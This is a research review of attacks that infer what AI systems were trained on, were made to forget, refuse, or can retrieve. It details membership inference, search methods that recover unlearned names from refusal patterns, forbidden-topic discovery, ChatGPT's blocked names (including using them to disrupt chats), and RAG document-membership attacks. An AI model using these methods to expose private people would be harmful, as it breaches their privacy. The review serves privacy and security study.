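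Outside critics can't train 128 copies of a commercial model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker could do with a single, very close reference model. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model whose data and training recipe the Allen Institute for AI has published. They repeated a late stage of its training, 50 billion tokens long, with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in some documents of their own. They first paired documents by source, length and predictability, then randomly chose one from each of the 7,814 pairs to include. The institute's released model, which was trained without these swaps, served as the reference.

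The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one of each pair inserted once. Without a reference, the ordinary loss test had an AUC of 0.519, and the best alternative reached 0.566. A reference helped, especially if it was close to the twin:

| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to test a whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| The published model from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
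| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin, which no real attacker would have | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8. If half the candidates are members, 79% of the flagged documents are members. That share falls to 17% if 5% of the candidates are members, and to less than 1% if 0.2% are. A test that also allowed for the noise in each document's score caught 8.8% of members.

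The last column of the table is more encouraging for a publisher with many articles. With the twin as reference, 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, because effects too small to detect in one document add up across several. But the publisher would need a matched, unused document for each one tested.

Some documents were also much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition made papers easier to detect. The attack caught 41% of them after four copies and 79% after eight, though these figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found that repetition had much less effect, with a loss-based signal staying flat from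 one copy to 1,000. The results probably differ because Banaei and colleagues had a twin to compare with.

After the official follow-up training that turns OLMo into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. Chat models can therefore still carry traces of their training data, but the attacker needs the probability of every token to measure these traces, and a refusal doesn't provide those probabilities.

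### Comparison sets that gave the answer away

Several earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, well above what Hayes and colleagues found in ordinary conditions, but they used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem by comparing texts from before 2017 with texts from after the start of 2023. A reader can tell that a passage about a referendum held in February 2023 belongs to the second group without consulting the model. Banaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Das, Zhang and Tramèr in which simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks.

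Topic can mislead in the same way. In the OLMo experiment, most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and training on it also raised the average probability per token of scientific papers the model had never seen, by about 4.3%. Inserting a paper itself added only about another 2.3%. Someone who compared a physicist's paper with unrelated texts outside the training data would mostly detect that the model had been trained on other papers.

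*DE-COP* (2024) comes closer to an ordinary user's position because it works on models that reveal only their text. On these models, it reported an average accuracy of 72% at detecting suspect content. People did badly at the same task whether or not a book was recent, which the paper takes as a sign that the models had seen the books. This gives some reassurance that a book's date doesn't help identify the right answer, but software can detect differences in style that people miss. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) concludes that the signals used by existing attacks come mostly from wording and differences between the compared sets.

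A study of refusals could easily make the same mistake. If it compared hit songs with amateur poems, a higher refusal rate for the hits might reflect only their fame.

### Why these tests can't prove training on a given text

Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership inference attack can give convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. The accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning it would be unlikely to flag the text if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text, probably many times. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining.

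Testing the attack on other texts doesn't reliably show its false positive rate for a particular text. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that is easy for a model to predict half the time, even if the model never trained on it, while every other unseen text is hard to predict. The false positive rate would be zero when measured on the other texts but 50% for the text in question.

Publishing a text also changes what other people write, which is a problem even for the seemingly better comparison with an unpublished draft. Fans quote a released song and critics describe it, so a model may recognize it even if a filter removed the lyrics from its training data. The coin-toss experiment with songs has the same weakness. A difference in refusals would show that publication had some effect, but the model might have learned about the song from a review.

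The OLMo study doesn't overturn the argument about commercial models. It could estimate false positives because the institute had released its data, training recipe and finished model. Even with that access, it could rarely identify an individual document.

Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of proof. One is for a publisher to add a random identifier to each article before releasing it. The publisher later ranks all the possible identifiers by how easy the model finds them. If the model never trained on the article, the real identifier is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so

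false positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ number of possible identifiers

where *k* is the lowest rank that still counts as a hit. With nine-digit identifiers and a *k* of 1,000, the risk of a false accusation is at most one in a million. A publisher can also watermark its texts, which likewise has to happen before release.

The third kind, which works for texts that are already public, is getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce if it had never seen the words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses such passages as evidence about models whose makers haven't disclosed their training data, but only for the passages, not the whole books. Even this evidence needs care. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers found texts that a model could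 complete, removed them from its training data and retrained it. The new model could still complete some of them word for word, although the data no longer contained them under a common definition based on matching sequences. It had presumably learned them from near copies and fragments.

A copyright refusal withholds the very passage that could have served as evidence.

### Reading "I don't know" as absence

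An answer of "I don't know" about a report's conclusions may hint more strongly than a refusal that the report wasn't in the model's training data. But some models rarely give that answer when they lack the information, and guess instead.

The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

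wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

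These rates are a poor guide to how much a model knows. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with only a modest gain in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on the version of the test in use that September, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, so Argon was less accurate even though it guessed less. Argon's rate was 15% then, and fell to 4% after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Developers also influence how willing a model is to guess, and according to Artificial Analysis (2025), tests that don't penalize wrong answers give them a reason to build models that attempt every question.

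Suppose a researcher asks a model one question about each of 1,000 reports, half of which were in its training data, and each answer appears in only one report. Suppose also that the model retained the answers for 30% of the reports it trained on. When it lacks the answer, a model like Argon abstains 96% of the time, and one like GPT-6.2 Astra abstains 41% of the time (counting partial answers as abstentions). The first model would abstain on about 480 of the absent reports and 336 of the ones it trained on, and the second on about 205 and 144. In both cases, only 59% of the abstentions are for absent reports, compared with the 50% of all reports that were absent.

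In this example, guessing makes abstentions rarer but no less reliable. Abstentions are weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because models don't retain most of their training text. Guessing does more harm if the researcher can't check the answers. A report's author can recognize a wrong answer and count it as another "I don't know", but someone who hasn't read the report may mistake it for a correct one. Real models may guess more readily about half-familiar subjects, which would make their abstentions somewhat stronger evidence.

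A correct answer doesn't identify the source either. If a newspaper reveals a merger, dozens of others may repeat the story within hours, and a model that knows about the merger could have learned of it from any of them. Attacks that use a model's probabilities have a similar problem. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these attacks often flagged close neighbors of training items. The attacks could detect that a model had memorized something in a group of similar items, but not reliably which one it had trained on. Natural language is full of such near-duplicates, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out, and a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text.

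Whether it matters which document a model learned from depends on what the outsider wants. If a model can state a patient's diagnosis, the patient has lost their privacy, whichever document the diagnosis came from. But a newspaper suing over one article has to show that the model trained on that article.

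## Can refusals expose a list of forgotten people, forbidden topics or blocked names?

Refusals can expose such a list, and the clearest evidence comes from models trained to "forget" something. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) worked out which person or pair of companies a model had forgotten by asking it many questions and noting which it refused. This is the closest AI counterpart to a directory harvest attack. The evidence on forbidden topics and blocked names is less complete, because outsiders can seldom compare their findings with the real list.

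### Training a model to forget

Sometimes a developer needs to remove information from a finished model, perhaps because somebody has a legal right to have it deleted. The surest way would be to retrain the model without that information, but this is expensive. *Unlearning* instead gives the existing model further training meant to stop it revealing the information. The *forget set* contains the prompts and answers the developer wants to remove.

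Many unlearning methods teach the model to refuse. Au and colleagues tested three. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two replies to each question in the forget set, the original answer and something like "I don't know". Training then increases

(new probability of "I don't know" ÷ old probability) ÷ (new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

so the model comes to favor the refusal. Negative preference optimization (NPO) only makes the original answer less likely, and leaves open what the model will write instead. LUNAR changes the model's internal activity. It makes a question from the forget set produce activity like that of a question the model really can't answer, such as one about an invented person.

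These methods try to leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact, so the forgotten part stands out. Au and colleagues imagine a clinical assistant that has learned to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it refuses questions that pair this patient with HIV but answers similar questions about other patients, an outsider can guess the link.

### How the search works

The attacker sees only the model's text replies. They start with retained prompts, which are questions they know are not in the forget set. For example, "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" supplies a name and the template "Where was ___ born?" The attacker then puts every name into every template to produce the candidate list.

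The largest of the three datasets, TOFU, has 4,000 questions about fictional authors. The questions contain 223 names and 3,606 different wordings, many of which ask the same thing. The researchers used a language model to reduce the wordings to 74 templates, then kept the 30 with short, definite answers so that the model being tested would have to either give the fact or refuse.

A program then scores each reply by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm drawing a blank" and measuring how close the reply's meaning is to that of sample refusals. For each name, it keeps a running estimate of how likely the model is to have forgotten that name. A refusal raises the estimate and an answer lowers it. The program also gives less weight to templates that draw refusals for many unrelated names.

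The search uses up to 20% of its queries on a broad sample of names and templates. It uses at least 70% on promising combinations, chosen partly at random so that names with few tests also get tried. This can leave the leading name with thirty replies and the runner-up with two, so the search uses the last 10% to ask the same questions about all the leading names. Finally, it inserts the winning name into every template and keeps the questions that the model strongly refuses.

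The program gives a refusal up to four times as much weight as an answer. Au and colleagues argue that the model refuses nearly every question about a forgotten name, so an answer is only weak evidence. But if the model refused that reliably, an answer would be strong evidence that it had not forgotten the name. The extra weight makes more sense if the model refuses only some questions about a forgotten person. If it refuses 30% of those and 2% of questions about other people, a refusal makes the odds that the person was forgotten 15 times as high, while an answer lowers them by only about 29%.

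### What the search recovered

The researchers applied each unlearning method to three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma). The table gives averages over these nine combinations.

| Dataset | Candidates | Target identified | Target identified by random testing | Forgotten questions recovered | Share of recovered questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
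| DUSK | 71 names | 100% | 85% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs of companies | 100% | 30% | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 names | 100% | 19% | 87% | 58% |

Random testing used the same number of queries and the same scoring program, so the difference comes from how the search chose its questions. On PISTOL, Au and colleagues also asked all 18,216 possible questions, but this identified the right pair only 89% of the time. After unlearning a link between two companies, a model may also refuse questions about one of them and a third company. The targeted search distinguishes the real pair from these others by retesting the most suspicious candidates.

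A model can stop giving the forgotten answers and still reveal which questions it was trained to forget. After NPO training on PISTOL, the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, which is a perfect score on a standard test of unlearning. The search still recovered 96% of the forgotten questions, so a developer who relied on that test would miss the leak.

The search can also stop early once one name is clearly ahead. On TOFU it then needed an average of 2,488 queries, 99.7% fewer than the 804,138 needed to try all 223 names in all 3,606 wordings. But the search used a reduced set of 30 templates, and trying every name in those takes only 6,690 queries, so the search itself saved about 63%. Reducing the templates therefore probably cut the number of queries more than the search did. At one query a second, an attacker could send all 6,690 in under two hours. The search saved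 about 95% on PISTOL and 78% on DUSK, where the researchers did not reduce the templates.

### Where it did worse

The 100% figure comes from testing one forgotten target in each dataset. The researchers repeated the search with different models, methods and random starts, but another forgotten person might have been harder to identify.

Tests with two forgotten people at once used two different pairs on TOFU and two on DUSK. The true names always ranked highest, but the attacker doesn't know how many names to take, so the program cuts the ranking at the largest gap between neighboring scores. For one TOFU pair, it found only one of the two people in three of the nine runs and included an extra person in two others. It recovered 59% of the forgotten questions for that pair, compared with 97% for the other TOFU pair.

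A program that cuts at the largest gap will always flag someone, even if the model has forgotten no one. Questions about that person might not produce strong refusals in the last step, which would warn a careful attacker that the result may be wrong.

LUNAR leaked less of the forget set than the other methods. On TOFU, the search recovered 67% of the questions LUNAR had removed, compared with 100% for DPO and 95% for NPO. But LUNAR's refusals were more precise, so about 83% of the questions the search recovered were correct, compared with 43% for DPO, which had also made the models refuse many questions outside the forget set. When the researchers used all the raw wordings instead of the standard templates, the search found the right name in only half of the runs on Gemma, and the failures were concentrated in the LUNAR runs.

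The scoring was also generous, because the language model judging the results counted a recovered question as a match if it was about the same person and general topic as a forgotten one. For example, asking when an author was born would match asking whether the author's birth was documented. Knowing the topic may be enough for an attacker who wants to learn that a patient's records mention a hospital stay, but one who wants the exact question would succeed less often than the percentages indicate.

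### Could it work on a commercial chatbot?

Au and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to retained prompts that contain the forgotten names. They reason that most people have both public and private information, and that a developer usually removes only the private part. The attacker therefore starts with the right name on the candidate list, along with question templates that suit it.

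An attacker could easily write the templates, since anyone can think of questions about birthplaces, illnesses and court cases. Finding the names would be harder. The attacker could take them from a staff directory or a newspaper, as spammers took surnames from the census, but would miss anyone who doesn't appear there.

A commercial chatbot also lacks most facts about most people. Suppose it answers "I don't know" to 99% of questions about private individuals' illnesses because it never learned the answers. Even if it refuses every question in the forget set, a refusal can then multiply the odds that a particular person's illness is in that set by at most 1.01. The models in the experiment, however, had been trained on facts about all the fictional authors, so an unexplained gap stood out. The people most at risk would be those the chatbot has detailed information about, such as a politician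 whose career it can describe at length but whose old conviction it can't.

Earlier attacks on unlearning needed more information. According to Au and colleagues, a 2025 method called FUMA picks out the forgotten item from a pool it is given, and another method compares the model's behavior before and after unlearning. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses such traces to help developers identify copies of their models. The developer makes a model suppress chosen answers to a secret set of ordinary-looking questions, and can later check whether a suspected copy also gives those answers unusually low probabilities. This suggests that unlearning can leave a measurable mark even if the model never visibly refuses, although someone who sees only the model's text would have more trouble finding it.

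### Finding topics without a candidate list

Someone looking for forbidden topics may not know what to ask about. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) got candidate topics from the models themselves. They induced a model to list sensitive subjects, then used those subjects to elicit more.

They tested each term with six requests for help and counted it as refused if the model declined at least three. This threshold filters out occasional refusals: if a model independently refuses 10% of requests about a term, the chance of three or more refusals in six is under 2%. That chance rises to about 26% at a 30% refusal rate and 82% at a 60% rate. The list is therefore fairly reliable for topics the model nearly always or almost never refuses, but much less reliable for those in between.

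Simple questions such as "What do you think of [topic]?" revealed refusals about fraud or misinformation, but missed cases in which the model objected to the kind of request, such as being asked for its personal preferences. The researchers therefore had the model write fuller, more realistic requests for each term.

Rager and colleagues checked the method against a known list using Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training covers 36 topics. They report in the abstract that the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results by category add up to 30. Simply asking the model what it wouldn't discuss found 28 with fewer prompts, so the search's only advantage on this model was two extra topics, going by the category total.

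The search was much more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. When asked directly about its limits, the model listed some forbidden topics but left out the subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The search found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and the Chinese political system, among others.

DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out some reasoning before it answers. In a balanced set of 300 replies, this section was empty in 96% of the refusals, but also in about 64% of the other replies, so an empty section multiplied the odds of a refusal by only 1.5. Some of the non-refusals without reasoning were short and harmless. Others were longer and followed the official Chinese position, so missing reasoning could sometimes point to a sensitive subject that the model had not refused to discuss.

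Rager and colleagues also tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. The full version refused none of ten groups of political topics, but a compressed version, which stored its parameters less precisely to save computing power, refused all ten. Perplexity had tested the full version during development, but one of its engineers confirmed that its public service had been running the compressed one. The problem was fixed by April 8, 2025.

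The search can't determine why a model refuses a topic. The developer may have trained the model to refuse it, or the model may have generalized from other training. A researcher needs the training data to tell which happened, and that data was available for Tulu. The method also depends on a feature that most popular APIs did not offer.

### Refusals and omissions about politicians

In a broader comparison, Noels and colleagues requested information about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. About 3.3% of the 156,486 replies, or roughly 5,200, were refusals.

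Refusal rates varied with the language and the person's birthplace. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen were more likely to refuse questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Gemini refused far less with the adjustable filters off, but the two tests used different versions of the model, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

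These patterns suggest that some companies restrict what their models tell a domestic audience about politics. They are weaker evidence that any particular person's name is blocked. Some models said they didn't know who the person was, which may have been true. The model that classified the replies also mislabeled a Gemini answer as a refusal. That answer began with a note that two prominent men share the name Michael Collins. Errors like this make little difference to a comparison between countries, but they could put the wrong person on a list of forbidden names.

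A model can also learn a restriction that nobody at the company chose. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese. Presumably the models had learned from text that Chinese censors had already filtered.

Counting only refusals misses what the researchers call soft censorship, in which a model answers but leaves out something important. For each person, they identified the crimes, human rights issues and contributions to development goals that at least 80% of the models mentioned, then checked which models left them out. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such details.

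These omissions are harder to interpret than refusals. For people born in China, the models agreed on at least one accusation of a crime in only 9 of 57 cases. The models that omitted most also tended to write shorter answers. Most of the models used to set the 80% standard were Western, so a Chinese or Russian model could fall short of it just by prioritizing different facts. An outsider can recognize a refusal from the reply alone, but can notice an omission only by knowing what a complete answer would contain.

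### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, Reddit users began asking why ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It would start to answer, then delete the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The chat then ended. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the same thing happened if a user spelled the name backward and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, which suggests a filter was checking what ChatGPT wrote.

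People on social media tried other names and pooled their results. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A reader had already pointed out Hood's name about a year and a half earlier in comments on the technology site Techdirt, according to the site's article *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

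The signal was unusually clear because the error appeared every time somebody used one of these names, and ordinary names did not cause it. Ars Technica found that the names worked normally in OpenAI's API, so the model could write them and something in the ChatGPT app was stopping it. An outsider could use the API as a control, much as the Copilot researchers compared answers with the filter on and off.

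Finding the names was harder than confirming them. Users seem to have guessed names from news stories about people who had complained about ChatGPT or written about AI, so they would probably have missed a blocked person with no public connection to OpenAI. In 2025, the cartoonist Rall wrote in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that ChatGPT wouldn't discuss him either. He had written an article two years earlier accusing it of libel. Either users had missed his name or OpenAI had added it later.

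A more systematic search would have been possible, because one blocked name was enough to stop a whole answer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who can't get help sorting a class list because a student is called David Mayer. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of a million well-known names, scattered at random. Asking ChatGPT to repeat all million names in batches of 100 would take 10,000 requests. Repeatedly halving each failed batch to find the blocked name would take about seven more requests per blocked name, or around 10,700 requests in total.

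OpenAI said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that the company did not comment on individual cases. It then commented on Mayer's case, saying that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and removed the block. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) adds that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. OpenAI gave no such explanation for the other names, which continued to trigger the error. By calling one block a mistake and refusing to discuss the rest, it made the rest look deliberate, much as the clinic clerk's two different replies revealed who was a patient.

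The block showed that a name was on a list, but not whom it referred to. Online theories settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but ChatGPT would talk about "David de Rothschild", and he told The Guardian he had never asked for his name to be removed, as ZME Science reports. Another candidate was a theater professor who died in 2023 and whose name a Chechen rebel had used as an alias. A terrorist watch list had disrupted the professor's travel and bank transactions. OpenAI would not say whether there was any connection.

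The reason for a block was also uncertain. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley, a law professor, had written that it invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained publicly how to ask for the deletion of personal data. The other three of the six names have no clear public reason for a block. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, said he had made no request. His work and Turley's appear in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but 404 Media got no errors when it tested other writers whose work appears there. Ars Technica also got no error for Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

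Ars Technica inferred from this evidence that OpenAI had created the filter after Hood's complaint, to stop ChatGPT from inventing claims about people. Techdirt called this speculation. The Ars Technica writer replied in a comment on Techdirt that OpenAI read his work and had not disputed it, but that silence is weak evidence because OpenAI declines to comment on individual cases. His explanation is still the most likely one for Hood and Turley, though it is a guess for Faber and Zittrain.

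### Public scrutiny and private harm

The same search can uncover a company's unjustified restrictions or a private person's request for privacy. Public testing drew attention to the Mayer error, and OpenAI corrected it within about a week of the first Reddit questions. Outside tests of Perplexity's model showed that customers were getting censored answers from a product advertised as uncensored. In both cases, outsiders caught the problem before the company's own checks did.

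People on a list may also want it made public. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objected that an AI system could make a mistake about somebody and then erase them, with little chance of appeal. His name still produced the error in April 2025, when the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) tested it. ChatGPT couldn't have explained the block to him. When The New York Times asked it about Mayer, it replied that it could normally mention any name, presumably because the model had no information about the filter.

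Attackers who know which names are blocked can also use the filter to cause disruption, as they can with a known spamtrap. They could put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page, or hide one in an image to interrupt another user's chat. Ars Technica reports that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside demonstrated the image method with "David Mayer" in barely visible type.

Private people have the most to lose when a refusal reveals a blocked name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) discusses output filters as a way to meet requests under the right to be forgotten, and suggests that a company could also list names in the model's standing instructions and tell it to avoid them. If a job applicant's name then produced an error, an employer might suspect that the applicant had something to hide. The employer could be wrong about the reason, or the block could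 concern someone else with the same name.

By mid-2026, OpenAI had a formal process for these requests. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lets people ask OpenAI to remove information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Staff weigh each request against the public interest, considering factors such as the person's role in public life and the age of any criminal conviction. The document doesn't explain how OpenAI enforces a removal or what users see afterwards, so an applicant can't tell whether others would notice a successful request.

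Researchers can often study a list without publishing the names on it. Noels and colleagues needed only refusal rates by country and language to show that some models restrict domestic politics, and those rates can be reliable despite a few mistakes about individuals. An attacker looking for one patient or job applicant needs that person's entry. Topics are less sensitive than names, but publishing a method still carries a risk, since developers can train their models to defeat it. Rager and colleagues accept that risk because they think public awareness matters more, and they call for standard public audits of the models people use.

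## Can an assistant's "I don't know" reveal which documents it can search?

An assistant's "I don't know" can reveal whether it can search a particular document, if the person asking already has a copy or can guess its name. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that asks five ordinary-looking questions about each document. It detected up to 91% of the documents in a store while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. At the same error rate, the best attack for detecting a model's training data caught less than 10%, even with the help of a near-perfect reference model.

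### How the assistant looks things up

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that the system fetches for each question. This lets a company build an assistant on its own files without training a model on them. Ada Health's symptom checker, for example, searches a private collection of clinical information that its users never see. A typical system works like this:

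1. It may reword the question to make it clearer.
2. A program called a retriever turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with similar lists for the stored documents.
3. The retriever picks the few documents that match best.
4. The system puts their text into the model's prompt, along with the question.
5. The model answers from that text. Its instructions often tell it to say "I don't know" if the answer isn't there.

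The last instruction discourages the model from making things up. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of models for office use, checks whether they refuse when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer.

A RAG system is more like a mail server than a model without retrieval is, because it searches a collection and its reply reflects what it finds. But a mail server looks for one exact address, while a retriever returns the nearest documents even if none of them is relevant. "I don't know" therefore means the retrieved text didn't answer the question. To test for a particular document, an outsider has to ask a question whose answer appears only in that document.

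### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The outsider needs the document itself to write such questions, so the attack can reveal only that a known file is in the store, not the contents of an unknown one. That can still do harm, since finding a patient's record in a clinic's store shows that the clinic treats them.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a language model write 30 yes-or-no questions about each document. They put a short summary of the document before each question to help the retriever find it. For a paper on a sensor for spherical robots, one question was whether such robots have a sealed outer shell. A second model read the document and supplied the correct answers. The document's score was

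(correct answers − λ × "I don't know" replies) ÷ number of questions

where λ (lambda) sets the penalty for an abstention. Naseh and colleagues argue that "I don't know" is a stronger sign of absence than a wrong answer. A model may misread a document it has, but if it can't answer at all, it probably has nothing relevant.

Some earlier attacks asked whether a passage was in the model's context. A GPT-4o classifier for suspicious queries flagged all of these but only about 1% of the new questions.

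### Five open questions

Nguyen and colleagues used open questions instead, because a full answer contains more facts to check. A language model writes five questions that cover different parts of the document. The attacker splits each reply into separate claims and uses another program to judge whether the document supports them. A reply earns a point if the document supports at least one claim, and loses a point if any claim amounts to "I don't know". The document's score is the average over the five replies, so four supported answers and one abstention give 0.6. The attacker flags documents that score above a threshold. They set this threshold using documents whose status they already know.

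With Phi-4, the largest model tested, most documents outside the store had negative scores. An average score can be negative only if "I don't know" replies outnumber supported answers, so those replies contributed to the scores. The experiment doesn't show how well they would work alone.

Both teams used the same three public collections: NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition), SCIDOCS (scientific papers) and TREC-COVID (coronavirus research). For each collection, they tested 1,000 documents in the store and 1,000 outside it. The table shows the share of stored documents each attack detected at a 1% false positive rate. The first figure is for five open questions, and the second, from Naseh and colleagues' own tests, is for 30 yes-or-no questions.

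| Model answering the questions | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 78% / 90% | 91% / 89% | 71% / 52% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 36% / 51% | 62% / 67% | 31% / 29% |
| Command R (7 billion) | 42% / 83% | 88% / 91% | 50% / 30% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 34% / 62% | 31% / 76% | 33% / 26% |

Nguyen and colleagues report that their attack beat four earlier ones at this error rate in every combination. However, they allowed the yes-or-no attack only five questions too, and it then detected nothing in 11 of the 12 combinations. This may be largely because a model that guesses at random gets all five yes-or-no questions right about 3% of the time, so even requiring a perfect score can't keep false positives down to 1%. With 30 questions, a guessing model gets 22 or more right less than 1% of the time.

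With all 30 questions, the older attack did better in seven of the 12 combinations. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different retrievers, and only the system that Naseh and colleagues attacked reworded the questions. But it suggests that the newer attack's main advantage is its lower cost. At Phi-4's prices, testing 10,000 documents would cost about $2 with the newer attack and $34 with the older one, not counting the cost of writing the questions. *E-MIA* (2026) also goes beyond yes-or-no questions, using exam-style questions in four formats.

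At the best rate in the table, a flag multiplies the odds that a document is in the store by 91. If someone has a leaked contract and thinks there is an even chance that a certain law firm holds it, a flag raises that chance to about 99%. If they test thousands of documents and one in 1,000 is in the store, only about 8% of the flags are correct.

Many studies of training data were unreliable because the documents in the training set differed in date or topic from those outside it. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this problem by asking Llama 3.1 the same questions with retrieval turned off. The attack then did no better than guessing, so its success depended on retrieval.

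### Attempts to block the attack

Nguyen and colleagues also tested four defenses on Phi-4. Without a defense, the attack's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rewording the questions, shuffling the fetched documents, and telling the model not to repeat them each lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

Random noise in the model's output lowered it by up to 0.08. With the same noise, the yes-or-no attack did roughly no better than chance, because the noise could turn a "yes" into a stray word such as "according". The noise also garbled longer answers, so honest users would get worse responses.

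Detecting the attacker's questions was no easier. A language model used to detect suspicious queries flagged about 6% of the attacker's questions on two collections and 26% on the third. On TREC-COVID, it flagged ordinary questions slightly more often than the attacker's. Mirabel, a detector that flags questions unusually close to a single stored document, caught 99% of the attacker's questions on SCIDOCS but also flagged 88% of ordinary ones.

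The ordinary questions in these collections are about specific papers, which makes them look more like an attack. Mirabel's developers reported fewer false alarms on general-knowledge questions. But employees searching company files also ask about specific documents, so the higher false alarm rates from these collections may be more realistic for an office.

Neither team attacked a commercial product. The systems in both studies had explicit instructions to say "I don't know" when the documents didn't contain the answer. An assistant that fills gaps from its own knowledge or the web would give a weaker signal.

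### What weakens the signal

Before testing, Naseh and colleagues removed near-copies of the absent documents from the store. Real offices keep drafts, forwarded copies and contracts based on the same template, so an assistant asked about a missing document may answer from a similar one. In one false alarm, the retriever fetched the same similar paper for all 30 questions. A positive result may therefore mean only that the store holds something similar, though that could be enough for a competitor who wants to know whether a deal is under discussion.

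Llama 3.1 answered 23 of 30 questions about one absent paper without any documents, perhaps because it had learned the facts in training. Such answers can make an absent document look present. This wouldn't happen with an internal memo that was never public, so in this respect the attack might work better on private files than on the test collections. Llama also answered fewer questions when the retriever supplied irrelevant papers, which helps the attacker recognize absent documents.

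**Failed retrieval** was uncommon in the 30-question study, where the retriever found the right document for at least 93% of questions. More often, the model had the document but failed to find the answer in it, and occasionally the rewording step spoiled the question. Fetching more documents at a time also weakened the 30-question attack, but the five-question attack's performance stayed fairly steady when the number rose from three to 20.

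Short documents are naturally harder to test. A two-line email doesn't contain enough facts for 30 different questions, or perhaps even for five.

### "No access" and "no such file"

Anyone can question a public health chatbot, but nobody outside the company can read its files. In an office, where some employees can open files that others can't, a refusal can leak information more easily, because an employee may only need to guess a file's name.

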